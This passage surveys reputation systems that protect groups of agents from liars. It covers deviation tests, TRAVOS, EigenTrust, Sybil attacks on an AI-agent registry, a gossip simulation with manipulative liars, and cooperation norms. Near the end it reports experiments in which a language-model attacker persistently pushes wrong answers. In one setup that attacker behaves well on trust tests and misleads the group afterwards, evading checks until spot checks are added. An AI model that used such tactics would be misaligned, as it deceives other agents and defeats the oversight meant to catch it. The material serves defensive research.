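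Swapping the two counts, so that good agents looked bad and bad agents looked good, was the only type of lie that led agents to condemn the innocent. Successful false accusations peaked at around 300 when agents believed every report and around 15 when they used the test. Buchegger and Le Boudec acknowledge that a limit strict enough to achieve this also excludes some true reports, which reduces the possible gain in speed.

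In the same simulation, detection was fastest when agents also passed on what they had heard from others. Buchegger and Le Boudec still rejected this option because it counts the same evidence more than once, and their later work with colleagues found that it did not speed up detection.

Buchegger and Le Boudec (2003), in *A Robust Reputation System for Mobile Ad-hoc Networks*, tested the full system, with reporter trust, in a more realistic simulation of up to 50 wireless devices that moved around a square kilometre for 15 minutes. They compared giving reports a weight of 0.1 with ignoring them (a weight of 0). Even when half of the devices reversed their reports, devices detected misbehaviour significantly faster with reports than without, and the last devices to find out gained the most. The number of innocent devices condemned and of misbehaving devices cleared hardly changed as the share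 of liars rose from 10 to 50 and then to 90 per cent, but only if devices had to earn trust as reporters. When every device trusted every reporter, the deviation test no longer blocked anything.

In both simulations, misbehaving agents misbehaved from the start and never changed. The results therefore give little evidence about the harder case, in which a respected agent turns bad and the deviation test rejects the first truthful witnesses.

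### How many lies the test can withstand

Other simulations had suggested that the deviation test works almost as well without reporter trust. Mundinger and Le Boudec (2018), in *Analysis of a Reputation System for Mobile Ad-Hoc Networks with Liars*, therefore analysed the test by itself. Their model has one honest client and one liar, which can also stand for several liars. The client estimates θ, the true rate at which an adviser behaves well. Reputation here is this estimate, so a high value is good, unlike in the example above.

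A share *p* of the client's observations are its own experiences with the adviser. The rest are reports from the liar, which always claims that the adviser behaves as badly as possible. Each report puts the adviser's reputation at zero, so it passes the deviation test only if the client's own value for that reputation is *d* or less. The client counts an accepted report as ω bad experiences.

Because old evidence fades, each count settles at a level proportional to what the client adds to it in an average step. The good count gains *p*θ per step. The bad count gains *p*(1 − θ) from experience and, if the client accepts the lies, another (1 − *p*)ω. The client's estimate, which is the good count's share of the total, therefore settles at one of two values:

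- θ, the true rate, if the client rejects the lies
- *p*θ / (*p* + (1 − *p*)ω) if it accepts them

If the lower value is greater than *d*, accepted lies have no lasting effect. They cannot hold the reputation low enough for more lies to pass, so it climbs above *d*, the client starts to reject the lies, and the estimate returns to θ. Rearranging this condition gives the minimum share of direct observations:

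*p* > *d*ω / (θ − *d* + *d*ω).

For an adviser that behaves well 90 per cent of the time, with *d* = 0.3 and ω = 1, the right-hand side is 0.3/0.9. More than a third of the client's observations must be direct. The table shows the minimum for other advisers and for a smaller weight, with *d* still at 0.3:

| How often the adviser behaves well | Minimum direct share if ω = 1 | Minimum direct share if ω = 0.1 |
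|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33% | 5% |
| 50% | 60% | 13% |
| 40% | 75% | 23% |
| 30% or less | No protection | No protection |

The small weight that Buchegger and Le Boudec give to reports therefore protects the client far more than it might seem. The last row matters less, since lies can only make a bad adviser look worse. False praise has the same effect in reverse. If an adviser behaves well only 10 per cent of the time and the liar always reports perfect conduct, the client again needs more than a third of its observations to be direct.

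Mundinger and Le Boudec call the abrupt change at the threshold a phase transition. In the first example, a client with 34 per cent direct observations ends up close to the true value of 0.9. At 33 per cent, a second stable value appears at about 0.3.

In the equation that describes average behaviour, the starting reputation decides which of the two values the client reaches. A client that begins above *d* rejects the lies and reaches the true value, while one that begins at *d* or below accepts them and reaches the false value. But real observations arrive at random, and a lucky or unlucky streak can move the client from one value to the other. Mundinger and Le Boudec simulated an adviser that behaved well 80 per cent of the time, with *d* = 0.4 and ω = 1, which puts the threshold at one half. When 20 per cent of observations were lies, the reputation rose to about 0.8 in all 100 runs and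 stayed there, even if it started at 0. When 80 per cent were lies, it moved back and forth between about 0.16 and 0.8, wherever it started.

The starting reputation therefore has no influence in the long run. These moves are possible because old evidence fades, and the client in the second case had a short memory of about 20 observations. With a longer memory, it would probably stay at the false value much longer before a lucky streak moved it away.

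Mundinger and Le Boudec advise setting *d* just below the value to which accepted lies would pull the reputation. The client can then use as many reports as possible without letting the lies distort the reputation. This is difficult in practice because the right setting depends on θ, which the client is trying to find out.

The model is pessimistic because every report in it is a lie. The paper predicts that a client that also hears from honest reporters would do better, but leaves that case for later work. But the model is optimistic in assuming that the liar always makes the most extreme claim, which is the easiest kind to filter out. The threshold does not apply to a liar that moderates its claims to pass the test.

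### Scoring reporters against later experience

A client can wait to see whether a report proves accurate, rather than check whether it agrees with the client's current opinion. Yu and Singh do this in *Detecting Deception in Reputation Management* with a version of the weighted majority algorithm, a method for combining predictions from several advisers whose quality is unknown. Here the advisers are witnesses, who predict how a third agent will behave.

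Yu and Singh let witnesses express uncertainty. A witness divides its belief into three parts that add up to 1, for instance 0.8 for "trustworthy", 0 for "untrustworthy" and 0.2 for "don't know". The client gives each witness a weight that starts at 1. When it combines the testimonies, it multiplies the first two parts of each by the witness's weight and moves the remainder to "don't know", so a witness with a weight near zero has almost no influence.

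After the client has dealt with the agent itself, it converts each testimony into a probability of good conduct and compares this with its own rating. In the simplest version, it multiplies the witness's weight by

1 − (difference between prediction and experience)/2.

If a witness predicted 0.9 and the client's rating is 0.1, its weight falls by 40 per cent; if it had predicted 0.2, its weight would fall by 5 per cent. The factor is never greater than 1, so a witness that makes honest mistakes cannot regain the weight it has lost.

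Yu and Singh simulated 100 agents. Ten reported the opposite of what they had experienced, ten exaggerated slightly upwards, ten slightly downwards, and the rest were honest. Clients' predictions were off by 0.31 on average at first, by about 0.17 after 5,000 rounds, and by less than 0.05 after 8,000. One agent asked a question in each round, so each agent had asked about 80 questions by round 8,000. By round 5,000, the average weight of the witnesses that reversed their ratings had fallen to about 0.2. Consulting six witnesses instead of one at that point reduced the error only from 0.20 to 0.17, much less than learning whom to believe did.

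*TRAVOS* (Teacy, Patel and colleagues, 2006) also judges reporters by later experience, using Beta distributions. A client asks others about an adviser only if it has too little confidence in its own evidence. It then estimates how accurate each reporter is likely to be and reduces the weight of the report accordingly.

Suppose a reporter states that an adviser kept its promises in 14 of 20 dealings, which gives a mean of 0.68. TRAVOS divides the scale from 0 to 1 into five bands, and this report falls in the band from 0.6 to 0.8. The client looks back at its own dealings with advisers that the same reporter had placed in that band:

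- If 7 of 10 such dealings went well, there is a 54 per cent probability that the true success rate lies in the band, so the reporter's accuracy score is 0.54.
- If only 1 of 10 went well, the score is below 0.001.
- If the client has no such dealings to look back on, the score is 0.2, because the band covers a fifth of the scale.

The client then moves the report's mean and spread towards those of a flat distribution, which represents no information. With a score of 0.54, the report of 20 dealings counts as about four, 2.6 good and 1.4 bad. The same report would count as about one dealing if it came from an unknown reporter, and as none if the reporter's score were near zero.

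The shrinking also guards against inflated evidence. Teacy and colleagues show that when a client combines an honest record of about 800 dealings with a mean of 0.66 and a report that claims about 10,000 dealings with a mean of 0.5, the combined mean is 0.51, so the honest record has almost no influence. Buchegger and Le Boudec's system is also vulnerable to inflated reports, because *w* multiplies whatever counts the reporter claims. With a weight of 0.1, a report that claims 1,000 observations counts as much as 100 of the client's own if it passes the deviation test.

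Teacy and colleagues compared TRAVOS with a version of the Beta Reputation System that ignores opinions far from the majority. A client with no experience of 101 service providers judged them using ratings from 20 reporters. Lying reporters inverted their ratings. When some or all of the reporters lied, TRAVOS was always at least as accurate as the majority filter and, unlike the filter, it improved as the client gained experience with the reporters. When all 20 reporters lied, both methods did worse than a client that assumed every provider was reliable half the time. The majority filter had a small advantage only when all reporters were honest but imprecise and the client had dealt with each reporter fewer than ten times.

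Learning takes time even in favourable conditions. When half of the reporters lied and the client had only ten past dealings with each, adding their reports to its own experience temporarily made its judgements worse. With 20 past dealings, this effect disappeared.

Scoring witnesses by the client's later experience is better for the first truthful witness than the deviation test is. If an adviser turns bad and the client discovers this for itself, the witness that warned it early gains credibility relative to those that kept praising the adviser, and the client will be more likely to heed that witness's next warning.

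A client has to deal with an adviser to find out whether a report about it was true. If the client heeds a warning and stays away, it learns nothing about the reporter. A liar that only slanders honest advisers may therefore never lose credibility, and an honest witness gets no credit for an accurate warning that the client heeded. Clients could fix this by occasionally testing a warning when little is at stake.

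A scoring system can also fail if an adviser treats its clients differently. A witness that the adviser served well will look like a liar to a client it cheated. TRAVOS would discount that witness's reports even if they were honest. This is sensible if the client only needs to predict its own treatment, but wrong if it needs to identify liars. Both methods also assume that conduct is stable. Yu and Singh assume consistent witnesses for simplicity, and Teacy and colleagues leave changing behaviour for future work. A reporter that tells the truth for a year to prepare for one profitable lie would deceive either system at least once.

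### EigenTrust and its trusted starting points

A new client has no experience to use in scoring anyone. *EigenTrust* addresses this by letting agents use one another's judgements across the whole network. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina designed it for networks where users download files directly from one another and some offer fake files (*The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*).

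Each agent counts its good downloads from another agent, subtracts the bad ones, and replaces a negative result with zero. It then divides its scores by their sum, so that every agent has one unit of trust to distribute. This stops liars from gaining influence by handing out enormous scores. An agent's global trust is the sum of the trust it receives from others, each share multiplied by the giver's own global trust. Since everyone's trust depends on everyone else's, the algorithm starts from a guess and repeats the calculation until the values stop changing. In a simulated network of 1,000 agents, fewer than ten repetitions were enough.

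The result has a simple interpretation. Imagine a visitor that moves from agent to agent and always chooses the next one in proportion to the current agent's trust. An agent's global trust is the share of time the visitor spends there. If a clique of liars trusts only its own members, a visitor that enters will never leave, and the clique eventually collects all the trust in the network. To prevent this, Kamvar and colleagues choose a few pre-trusted agents, such as the network's founders, and at each step the visitor returns to one of them with probability *a*:

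new trust = (1 − *a*) × trust received from others + *a* × pre-trusted share.

Suppose honest and pre-trusted agents mistakenly give 2 per cent of their trust to the clique. Without the returns, the clique ends up with all the trust. If *a* is 0.1, it ends up with about 15 per cent, which is more than it deserves but not enough to control the network. This protection depends on the pre-trusted agents being honest, and Kamvar and colleagues warn that the method suffers if even one of them belongs to the clique.

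Kamvar and colleagues tested EigenTrust with 63 good agents, three of them pre-trusted, and malicious agents making up as much as 70 per cent of the network. In the simplest test, the malicious agents did not know one another at the outset, always provided fake files, and gave good ratings to others that did the same. With EigenTrust, only about 10 per cent of downloads were fake, and much of that came from good agents, which provided unusable files by mistake 5 per cent of the time. For this test, the researchers assumed that the network calculated the trust values correctly. In practice, several agents calculate each value and settle disagreements by majority vote, and Kamvar and colleagues note that a coordinated group of more than 40 per cent of the network could influence the results.

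EigenTrust has a more basic limitation for a group that depends on warnings, because it spreads praise but not complaints. It replaces negative totals with zero, so it treats an agent that has cheated someone ten times the same as one that person has never met. This works in a file-sharing network, where users can choose from many sources and avoid those that nobody recommends. But the algorithm reacts slowly when a respected agent turns bad. A user with 50 good downloads from an agent needs 50 bad ones before the total falls to zero.

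EigenTrust also assumes that agents that provide good files give honest ratings. Buchegger and Le Boudec rejected this assumption when they separated reporter trust from reputation. Some malicious agents can exploit it by providing good files to earn trust, then passing that trust to others that provide fake ones. Donato, Paniccia and colleagues report that EigenTrust performs poorly against an attack organised by two kinds of malicious agents, but copes well with three other coalition attacks.

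### Waiting for several witnesses

The simplest rule, which needs no scores, is for a client to ignore complaints about an adviser until it has received them from *k* independent witnesses. *Revisiting Gossip Protocols* (Habiba and Khan, 2025) suggests a similar rule for large groups of AI agents, in which an agent accepts information only if it passes integrity checks or several other agents corroborate it.

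A larger *k* protects honest advisers but lets deceptive ones claim more victims. Suppose an honest adviser has 20 clients, and each has a 5 per cent chance of filing a false complaint, independently of the others. Suppose also that half of a deceptive adviser's victims report what happened. If the news spreads instantly, the trade-off looks like this:

| Complaints required (*k*) | Chance that the group condemns the honest adviser | Average number of victims before it condemns the deceptive one |
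|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 2 |
| 2 | 26% | 4 |
| 3 | 8% | 6 |

Requiring three complaints removes most of the danger from isolated liars but results in four more victims. Unlike the deviation test, the rule does not depend on what clients believed before, so a good reputation cannot protect an adviser once three victims have complained.

But the rule counts only complaints, not satisfied clients. The good plumber in Jurca and Faltings's example fails one job in ten. With 20 clients who all report honestly, the plumber has a 32 per cent chance of getting at least three complaints, and with 100 clients this is almost certain. A fixed *k* therefore suits offences that honest agents hardly ever commit, such as taking a secret commission. For ordinary bad results, a client should compare the number of complaints with the number of jobs, as with the Beta counts.

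Some systems combine the rule with a penalty for accusers who stand alone. Buchegger and Le Boudec describe a design by Paul and Westhoff for wireless networks in which a device that makes an accusation alone is itself accused of misbehaviour. They object that this may also silence truthful witnesses, who cannot know whether anyone will back them. A milder version would not blame the lone accuser, but would keep the complaint on file and wait for others before acting on it.

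Everything in the table depends on the witnesses being independent, so the rule should count only signed, first-hand reports. Even then, three liars who coordinate can condemn any adviser they choose. A single liar with three accounts can do the same, because a signature shows which account wrote a report but not who controls it.

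## False accusations, false praise and new identities

Extra accounts are only one of the ways in which deceivers can exploit the reports a group relies on. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) lists five attacks and advises designers to assume that the attacker knows the system's rules. Each attack has a common countermeasure, and each countermeasure costs honest agents something:

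| Attack | What the deceiver does | Countermeasure | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| False accusation | Reports bad conduct that never happened, often by a competitor | Reject reports that differ too much from what the receiver believes, or wait for several witnesses | The group acts later on true warnings |
| Mutual praise | Vouches for other deceivers, which do the same in return | Count praise only if it comes through agents the receiver already trusts | Honest agents without connections get no credit |
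| Honest conduct until trusted | Gives good advice for a while, then cheats | Let old evidence fade and keep testing | Honest agents must keep proving themselves |
| Sybil attack | Poses as many agents | Charge for identities, or check who is behind them | Poor agents stay out, or everyone loses some privacy |
| Whitewashing | Drops an identity with a bad reputation and returns under a new one | Distrust newcomers | Honest newcomers suffer too |

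### Sharing only complaints or only praise

A group can block some of these lies by exchanging only one kind of report. Sharing only praise prevents agents from slandering an honest adviser, while sharing only complaints prevents deceivers from praising one another. Buchegger and Le Boudec point out that each choice leaves the other kind of lie possible.

They cite a complaint-only design by Aberer and Despotovic, which stores every complaint with several agents. Before dealing with a stranger, an agent asks the agents storing complaints about that stranger, and it can also look up complaints about those that answer. But like the rule that waits for several witnesses, this design ignores satisfied clients. It also encourages whitewashing, because an agent that takes a new identity has no complaints against it and so looks perfect.

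In a system that records only praise, a deceiver gains little by changing its name, because the new identity starts with none. But a known cheat looks no worse than a newcomer, as in EigenTrust. Buchegger and Le Boudec therefore collect both praise and accusations, and must filter out false reports of both kinds.

### Why cheap identities make newcomers suspect

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) worked out how much cooperation a group can sustain if anyone can take a new name for free. In their model, members meet in random pairs, and each one cooperates or cheats. Two cooperators get 1 point each, and two cheats get nothing. If only one cheats, it gets 2 points and its victim loses 1. After every round, some members leave for good and newcomers replace them. Everyone can look up what each identity has done, but not who is behind it.

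If identities are permanent, a simple rule keeps almost everyone honest: members cooperate with newcomers and with those that followed the rule in the last round, and cheat the rest. This rule fails if members can freely take new identities, because a member can cheat, drop its name, and return as a newcomer that everyone treats well.

Friedman and Resnick's solution is to make newcomers "pay their dues". When a newcomer meets an established member, the newcomer must cooperate, but the established member sometimes cheats. Suppose a tenth of the members leave after each round, and established members cheat newcomers with probability *q*. A member that breaks the rule gains 1 point now. If it then returns under a new name, its expected loss in the next round has two parts:

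- It has a 90 per cent chance of meeting an established member, which costs it 2 points with probability *q*, because it gets −1 instead of 1.
- It has a 10 per cent chance of meeting a newcomer, from which it could have taken an extra point with probability *q* under its old name.

Together these come to 1.9*q*. The member has only a 90 per cent chance of still being in the group, so it gains nothing by breaking the rule if 0.9 × 1.9*q* is at least 1. Established members must therefore cheat newcomers in at least about 58 per cent of their meetings.

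With these dues, the group loses about 5 per cent of what full cooperation would bring. If a share *r* of members leaves each round, the loss is *r*/(2 − *r*), so groups with high turnover lose more.

Punishing newcomers only after a round in which somebody cheated would spare few of them in a large group, because somebody cheats or makes a mistake in nearly every round. Friedman and Resnick prove that under these conditions no stable rule achieves noticeably more cooperation than dues do. Real groups have similar customs. When strangers on the internet traded cards for the game Magic, the trader without an established reputation had to send their card first.

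The proof assumes that the public record is true. Friedman and Resnick leave false reports aside, though they mention that eBay users apparently hesitated to complain for fear of retaliation. If liars can add to the record, an honest agent with an undeserved bad reputation has the same reason as a deceiver to change its name, and the group will be equally suspicious of both.

An entry fee would let a group trust newcomers, but it may keep out poor agents, including honest ones. Suppose a poor member values money 100 times as much as a rich one. To stop the rich member from cheating for 1 point and buying a new name, the fee must be worth at least 1 point to the rich member, so it is worth at least 100 points to the poor one. If a tenth of members leave each round, the average member stays for ten rounds and can expect about 10 points in all, so the poor member won't join.

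Friedman and Resnick prefer a system in which each person can get only one identifier per community. An intermediary checks who is applying and certifies one identifier without seeing it. The encryption method works like signing a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper, which copies the signature onto the letter inside. The intermediary could still guess which identifier belongs to whom by noting who applied just before a new one appeared, so applicants should wait before using theirs. Everyone must trust the intermediary to check identities, and an honest member can't escape a false accusation by starting again.

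### Fake reviewers in a live registry

Easily created identities can already undermine reputation systems in markets for AI agents. ERC-8004, launched in January 2026, is a standard for registering AI agents and recording feedback about them on blockchains, which are shared public ledgers. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined all activity under the standard on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026, covering more than 170,000 registered agents and 150,000 feedback records. Owners can't rate an agent from the account that registered it, but other accounts can rate the agent without having dealt with it, and anyone can open as many accounts as they like.

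| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers that showed signs of a Sybil attack | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no valid feedback once those reviewers are excluded | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of faking or destroying a reputation | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

A single false accusation could also outweigh any number of honest ratings. The agent with the most feedback had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9. Since the registry sets no scale for ratings, one rating of about −155,000 would bring that average down to zero. The standard warns against using plain averages and leaves filtering to others, so these figures describe the raw data a reputation system would have to filter. But Xiong and colleagues found that the expected system for judging reviewers did not exist yet.

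Payments are harder to fake than ratings because they cost money. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) rates a provider by the chains of payments that connect it to agents the buyer already trusts. The method was tested on records of 66 million payments by AI agents, worth $6.1 million, with simulated attackers and 813 buyers. Manipulating the ratings cost 20 per cent of what those buyers had spent in total, and was about 23 times harder than under a standard method that relies on similarities between buyers. A new honest provider presumably has few such connections either, so this method also puts newcomers at a disadvantage until they build them.

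*AgentValve* (2026) also uses a network of trust, to limit how much money clients can lose to dishonest providers. This lets an attacker pose as a buyer, send payments through honest agents and then give them falsely bad ratings, which uses up capacity that honest payments need.

### The reputation game

A deceiver may not need extra accounts if it chooses its listeners and topics well. *A Reputation Game Simulation*, by Torsten Enßlin, Viktoria Kainz and Céline Bœhm, tests this with small groups of agents that do nothing but gossip. In each round, every agent starts one conversation, choosing a partner and an agent whose honesty they will discuss. Both partners state an opinion and then revise their beliefs. They store each opinion as a Beta distribution, based on how many honest and dishonest statements they think that agent has made.

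An honest speaker states what it believes. A liar starts from what it thinks the listener believes, then shifts this upwards when talking about itself or its friends and downwards when talking about its enemies. An agent's friends are those that have recently spoken better of it than most others have. In one in ten lies, the speaker "blushes" and the listener knows that it lied.

The simulation includes five kinds of listener:

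- A naive agent believes everything.
- A deaf agent ignores what the speaker states, and judges it only by its blushes and its existing reputation.
- An uncritical agent uses the same signs but also learns from the statement. It recognises confessions, in which a speaker describes itself as much less honest than the listener had thought, and treats them as true.
- A critical agent also considers how much the statement would change its own opinion. It compares this surprise with the median surprise of the last ten messages, and is more doubtful if the new one is larger.
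- A smart agent also keeps track of what the speaker seems to believe and what it seems to want others to believe, and checks which of the two the statement fits better.

All listeners except naive agents estimate how likely a message is to be honest and weight it accordingly. The critical agent's rule resembles the deviation test, but its limit changes with experience, and a deceiver can exploit that change.

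#### Propaganda

Enßlin and colleagues had a liar called Red repeatedly tell three honest agents that Red was extremely honest. Each claim was as strong as a record of 1,000 honest statements and no lies, and Red never blushed. On a scale from 0 to 1, Red's reputation started at 0.2 with Black, 0.5 with Cyan and 0.8 with Yellow.

If the three listeners were uncritical and could not talk to one another, Red quickly convinced them all. If they were critical, Black and Cyan at first trusted Red less than before, but began to trust it more after five rounds of propaganda. The constant exaggeration had raised the median surprise, so each new claim seemed less unusual and changed their opinions more. Black had been the most sceptical, so it experienced the largest surprises and its limit rose the most, which made it the most vulnerable of the three. Red's success was temporary because the listeners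 still considered most of its claims lies, and its reputation collapsed once the claims added nothing new.

In another version, each critical listener honestly told the other two what it thought of Red after every dose of propaganda. Cyan and Yellow came to trust each other and to distrust Red. Black had a very good reputation at first, but it and the other two lost trust in each other. Black believed the propaganda more than it had when it could not talk to anyone, because Cyan's and Yellow's differing opinions raised its surprise limit further. When the experimenters made Black a smart listener, it wavered for a while, then recognised the propaganda and convinced the others too.

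These are single runs with no random events, so they show what can happen but not how often. They suggest that a deviation test should not adjust its limit automatically to the reports it receives, because this creates a weakness that a fixed limit doesn't have.

#### Flattery, self-praise and slander

Enßlin and colleagues compared strategies by running each version of a three-agent game 100 times. Black was honest in 97 per cent of its statements and Cyan in 80 per cent. As an ordinary agent, Red was honest in either 27 or 14 per cent of its statements (the paper gives both figures). With every other strategy, it always lied.

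| Red's strategy | What Red does | Red's reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Chooses partners and topics at random | 0.2 on average |
| Deceptive | Always lies | 0.4 on average |
| Clever | Also keeps track of what others believe | About 0.4 on average |
| Manipulative | Also flatters listeners, preferring those with bad reputations | Highest average; exceeds 0.95 nearly five times as often as with the clever strategy |
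| Dominant | Clever, and mostly praises itself to agents with good reputations | About 0.4 on average; exceeds 0.95 ten times as often as with the clever strategy |
| Destructive | Clever, never blushes, and slanders its enemies to agents with good reputations | 0.45 on average |

*Manipulative communication in humans and machines*, from the Max Planck Institute for Astrophysics, explains that flattery of dishonest agents works because they lie often and praise their friends when they do. The destructive strategy is closest to false accusation. It rarely gave Red an excellent reputation, but it often left Black and Cyan with almost none. In games with four or five agents, it earned Red a higher average reputation than flattery or self-praise did.

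Even when Red was an ordinary agent, Black, the most honest member of the group, was at a disadvantage. Its reputation averaged about 0.65, with individual values clustered around 0.93 and 0.33. Black kept stating what it believed when the group's opinion had moved elsewhere, and the others took the disagreement as a sign of lying. Enßlin and colleagues call this the Cassandra syndrome, after the prophet in Greek myth whom nobody believed. Liars avoid it by telling listeners something close to what they already think. The deviation test creates the same problem for the first witness to speak against a popular adviser.

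Enßlin and colleagues caution that the game is chaotic and that its numbers illustrate possibilities rather than prove anything. The game is also harder for honest agents than most real situations, because no player can check a statement against events, whereas the five purchasing programs could see whether the parts broke.

### A persistent accuser

Repetition can also work on agents that don't track surprises. In the idw press notice *When Stubbornness Becomes a Security Problem* (2026), the researcher Samira Abedini compares a manipulative AI agent to a neighbour who keeps claiming that you make noise at night. The other neighbours disagree at first. Whether they change their minds depends on how easily they give way and on how stubborn and well connected the accuser is.

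The research behind this comparison is by Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*. They use the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which social scientists developed to describe how opinions form in groups. In each round, an agent's new opinion is

*g* × initial opinion + (1 − *g*) × [*h* × current opinion + (1 − *h*) × average of its neighbours' opinions].

Here *g* is the agent's attachment to its initial opinion and *h* is its reluctance to change its current one. The average gives more weight to agents that this agent trusts more. The model assumes that *g*, *h* and these weights stay constant, and that no new evidence arrives.

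Suppose an accuser is certain that an adviser is dishonest and never changes its mind. Nine other agents start out certain that the adviser is honest but have no lasting attachment to that view (*g* = 0). Each round, they form a new opinion by giving half the weight to their current opinion and half to the group's average, in which the accuser counts for a tenth. Their remaining confidence in the adviser therefore falls by 5 per cent per round. After 14 rounds, they think the adviser is more likely dishonest than honest, and after 45 they are 90 per cent sure, although the accuser has produced no evidence. Giving the accuser less weight would only delay this result.

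If the others keep some attachment to their initial opinions, they end up with a mixture. Let ψ be the share of an agent's final opinion that comes from other agents rather than from its own initial view. In a group of *N* agents that all talk to one another, the accuser determines more than half of the group's average opinion if the weight the others give it exceeds

(*N* − 2)/*N* × (1 − ψ)/ψ.

For ten agents, the accuser needs these weights:

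| Share of final opinion that comes from others (ψ) | Weight the accuser needs |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9% |
| 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 80% |

An agent that weighted its nine peers equally would give each 11 per cent, so very impressionable agents would follow the accuser even if they trusted it no more than anyone else. If all messages pass through the accuser, the weight no longer matters because the others never hear from anyone else. The accuser then dominates a group of ten whenever ψ is above 0.44. In a larger group where everyone talks to everyone and gives all members equal weight, a single accuser has less influence.

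Abedini and colleagues tested the theory with six language models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. The agents discussed multiple-choice questions for ten rounds, while one attacker defended a wrong answer. The theoretical model accounted for 85 to 98 per cent of the variation in the agents' changing opinions. In groups of six, agents that started with the right answer ended with a wrong one in 65 per cent of cases if the attacker was at the centre of the network, 33 per cent if everyone talked to everyone, and 24 per cent if the attacker was at the edge. These figures count only questions that such groups got right when there was no attacker.

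The questions concerned common sense and the choice of software tools, so the experiment doesn't show directly how agents respond to an accusation. They might resist accusations less, since an agent that has never dealt with the accused has no firm opinion of its own. Making agents more stubborn would protect them but also make them slower to accept true warnings. Counting each witness only once would remove the accuser's main advantage without this drawback.

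### Earning trust in order to abuse it

Abedini and colleagues also tried to reduce the attacker's influence by giving each agent a trust score. Before the discussions began, every agent answered ten test questions whose correct answers the system's owner knew. The others then saw a score based on its accuracy and had instructions to rely on it. This worked well until the attacker answered the test questions correctly and began to mislead the group afterwards. The table shows how often the attacker succeeded, averaged over all the networks tested:

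| Model | No trust scores | Scores from the test, attacker also misleads in the test | Scores from the test, attacker behaves well in the test | Same attacker, with later spot checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 22% | 3% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9% | 2% | 95% | 15% |

Trust scores that never changed after the test left the group far worse off than having no scores, because they led everyone to believe the attacker. In the spot checks, the owner updated the scores on a random fifth of the later questions, so the attacker could not tell when to behave. These checks helped a great deal, but with two of these three models the attacker still did better than it had against a group without scores. They also require somebody to know the right answers to a fifth of the questions, which is difficult when the effects of bad advice take years to appear.

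## Cutting off agents with a bad reputation

A warning protects a group only if the agents that believe it treat the deceiver differently. They can do this in several ways, and each has its own price:

| What the other agents do | What the deceiver loses | What it may cost them |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore its advice | Its influence, and any commission it earned that way | Good advice it might have given |
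| Ignore its reports | Its power to slander rivals and praise accomplices | True warnings it might have sent |
| Refuse to help it | The benefit of each favour | Their own reputation |
| Drop their link to it | All contact with them | The chance to notice that the accusation was false |

A client with plenty of other advisers loses little by ignoring one of them. An agent that refuses to help another seems to lose even less, because it keeps what it would have given up by helping. But others may see the refusal without knowing the reason.

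### Why refusing a cheat can look like cheating

Nowak and Sigmund noted that image scoring penalises an agent even for refusing to help a known cheat. Suppose agent A refuses the cheat. Agent B sees only that A refused someone, so it refuses A, and agent C then refuses B for the same reason. One cheat can ruin the reputations of many honest agents in this way. Wireless networks have the same problem, since a device that stops relaying a cheat's messages looks just like one that discards messages.

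A player that foresees losing help later for refusing a cheat would rather help the cheat. In Nowak and Sigmund's version with two scores, helping lowers the player's payoff by *c*. Refusing doesn't lower it at first, but the player later loses a benefit *b* if the next donor knows its score, which happens with probability *q*. If the other players check scores, helping the cheat is the better choice when *qb* > *c*, or *q* > *c*/*b*. Cooperation requires the same condition. So whenever players know enough about one another to make cooperation worthwhile, a selfish player does best to help cheats too, and nobody punishes them.

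The usual remedy is to take into account who needed the help. Theorists call rules that do this second-order norms. *Effect of memory, intolerance and second-order reputation on cooperation* (2020) compares three of them with image scoring. Under all four rules, helping a good agent earns a good reputation and refusing one earns a bad reputation. They differ only when the recipient is bad:

| Norm | Reputation for helping a bad agent | Reputation for refusing a bad agent | Cooperation in a simulation |
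|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | 51% |
| Simple standing | Good | Good | 75% |
| Stern judging | Bad | Good | 96% |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad | 24% |

The last column comes from Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*. They simulated 100 players that could help everyone, nobody, or only those with a good reputation, and that tended to copy successful players. Each favour gave the recipient five times what the helper gave up. Shunning did worst because it gives a bad reputation to anyone who meets a bad agent, whatever they do. Stern judging did best, and *Stern-Judging* reports that this norm also emerged through natural selection and mutation in an evolutionary model.

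In that simulation, everyone agreed on everyone's reputation. Suppose instead that A has heard a true warning about a deceiver and B has not. When A refuses the deceiver, B, following stern judging, concludes that A has wronged a good agent. If B then refuses A, agents that still think well of A will think badly of B. When Pires and colleagues let players hold private opinions, a norm close to stern judging produced almost no cooperation, while one close to image scoring still produced a moderate amount. A group with a strict norm must therefore make sure that warnings also reach those who will witness the punishment.

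Simple standing and stern judging also have a loophole, because a known cheat can regain a good reputation without helping anyone, simply by refusing another cheat. People seem to judge differently. In *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity*, Yamamoto, Suzuki and Umetani (2020) described everyday situations to participants, who rated justified refusals as neither good nor bad, although theory had suggested that stable cooperation requires people to approve of them. *Gradual reputation dynamics evolve and sustain cooperation in indirect reciprocity* describes an experiment with three levels of reputation: good, neutral and bad. Helping raised a donor's reputation by one level and refusing generally lowered it by one, but refusing a bad recipient left it unchanged. Under this rule, an honest agent can refuse a deceiver without damaging its own reputation,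 and a deceiver can't improve its reputation by refusing another.

Language models disagree about such cases. Pires and colleagues gave 21 models 43,200 short descriptions in which one person helped another or refused to, and asked whether the potential helper deserved a good reputation. Nearly all the models agreed when the recipient had a good reputation. When the recipient had a bad one, most approved of helping but differed over refusals, which put them between image scoring and simple standing. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging. When prompted to maximise cooperation, all the models tested moved towards image scoring, which condemns justified refusals. These models, which include GPT-4o and Grok 2, are now old, but in a group that mixes models, one agent might still punish a refusal that another considers justified.

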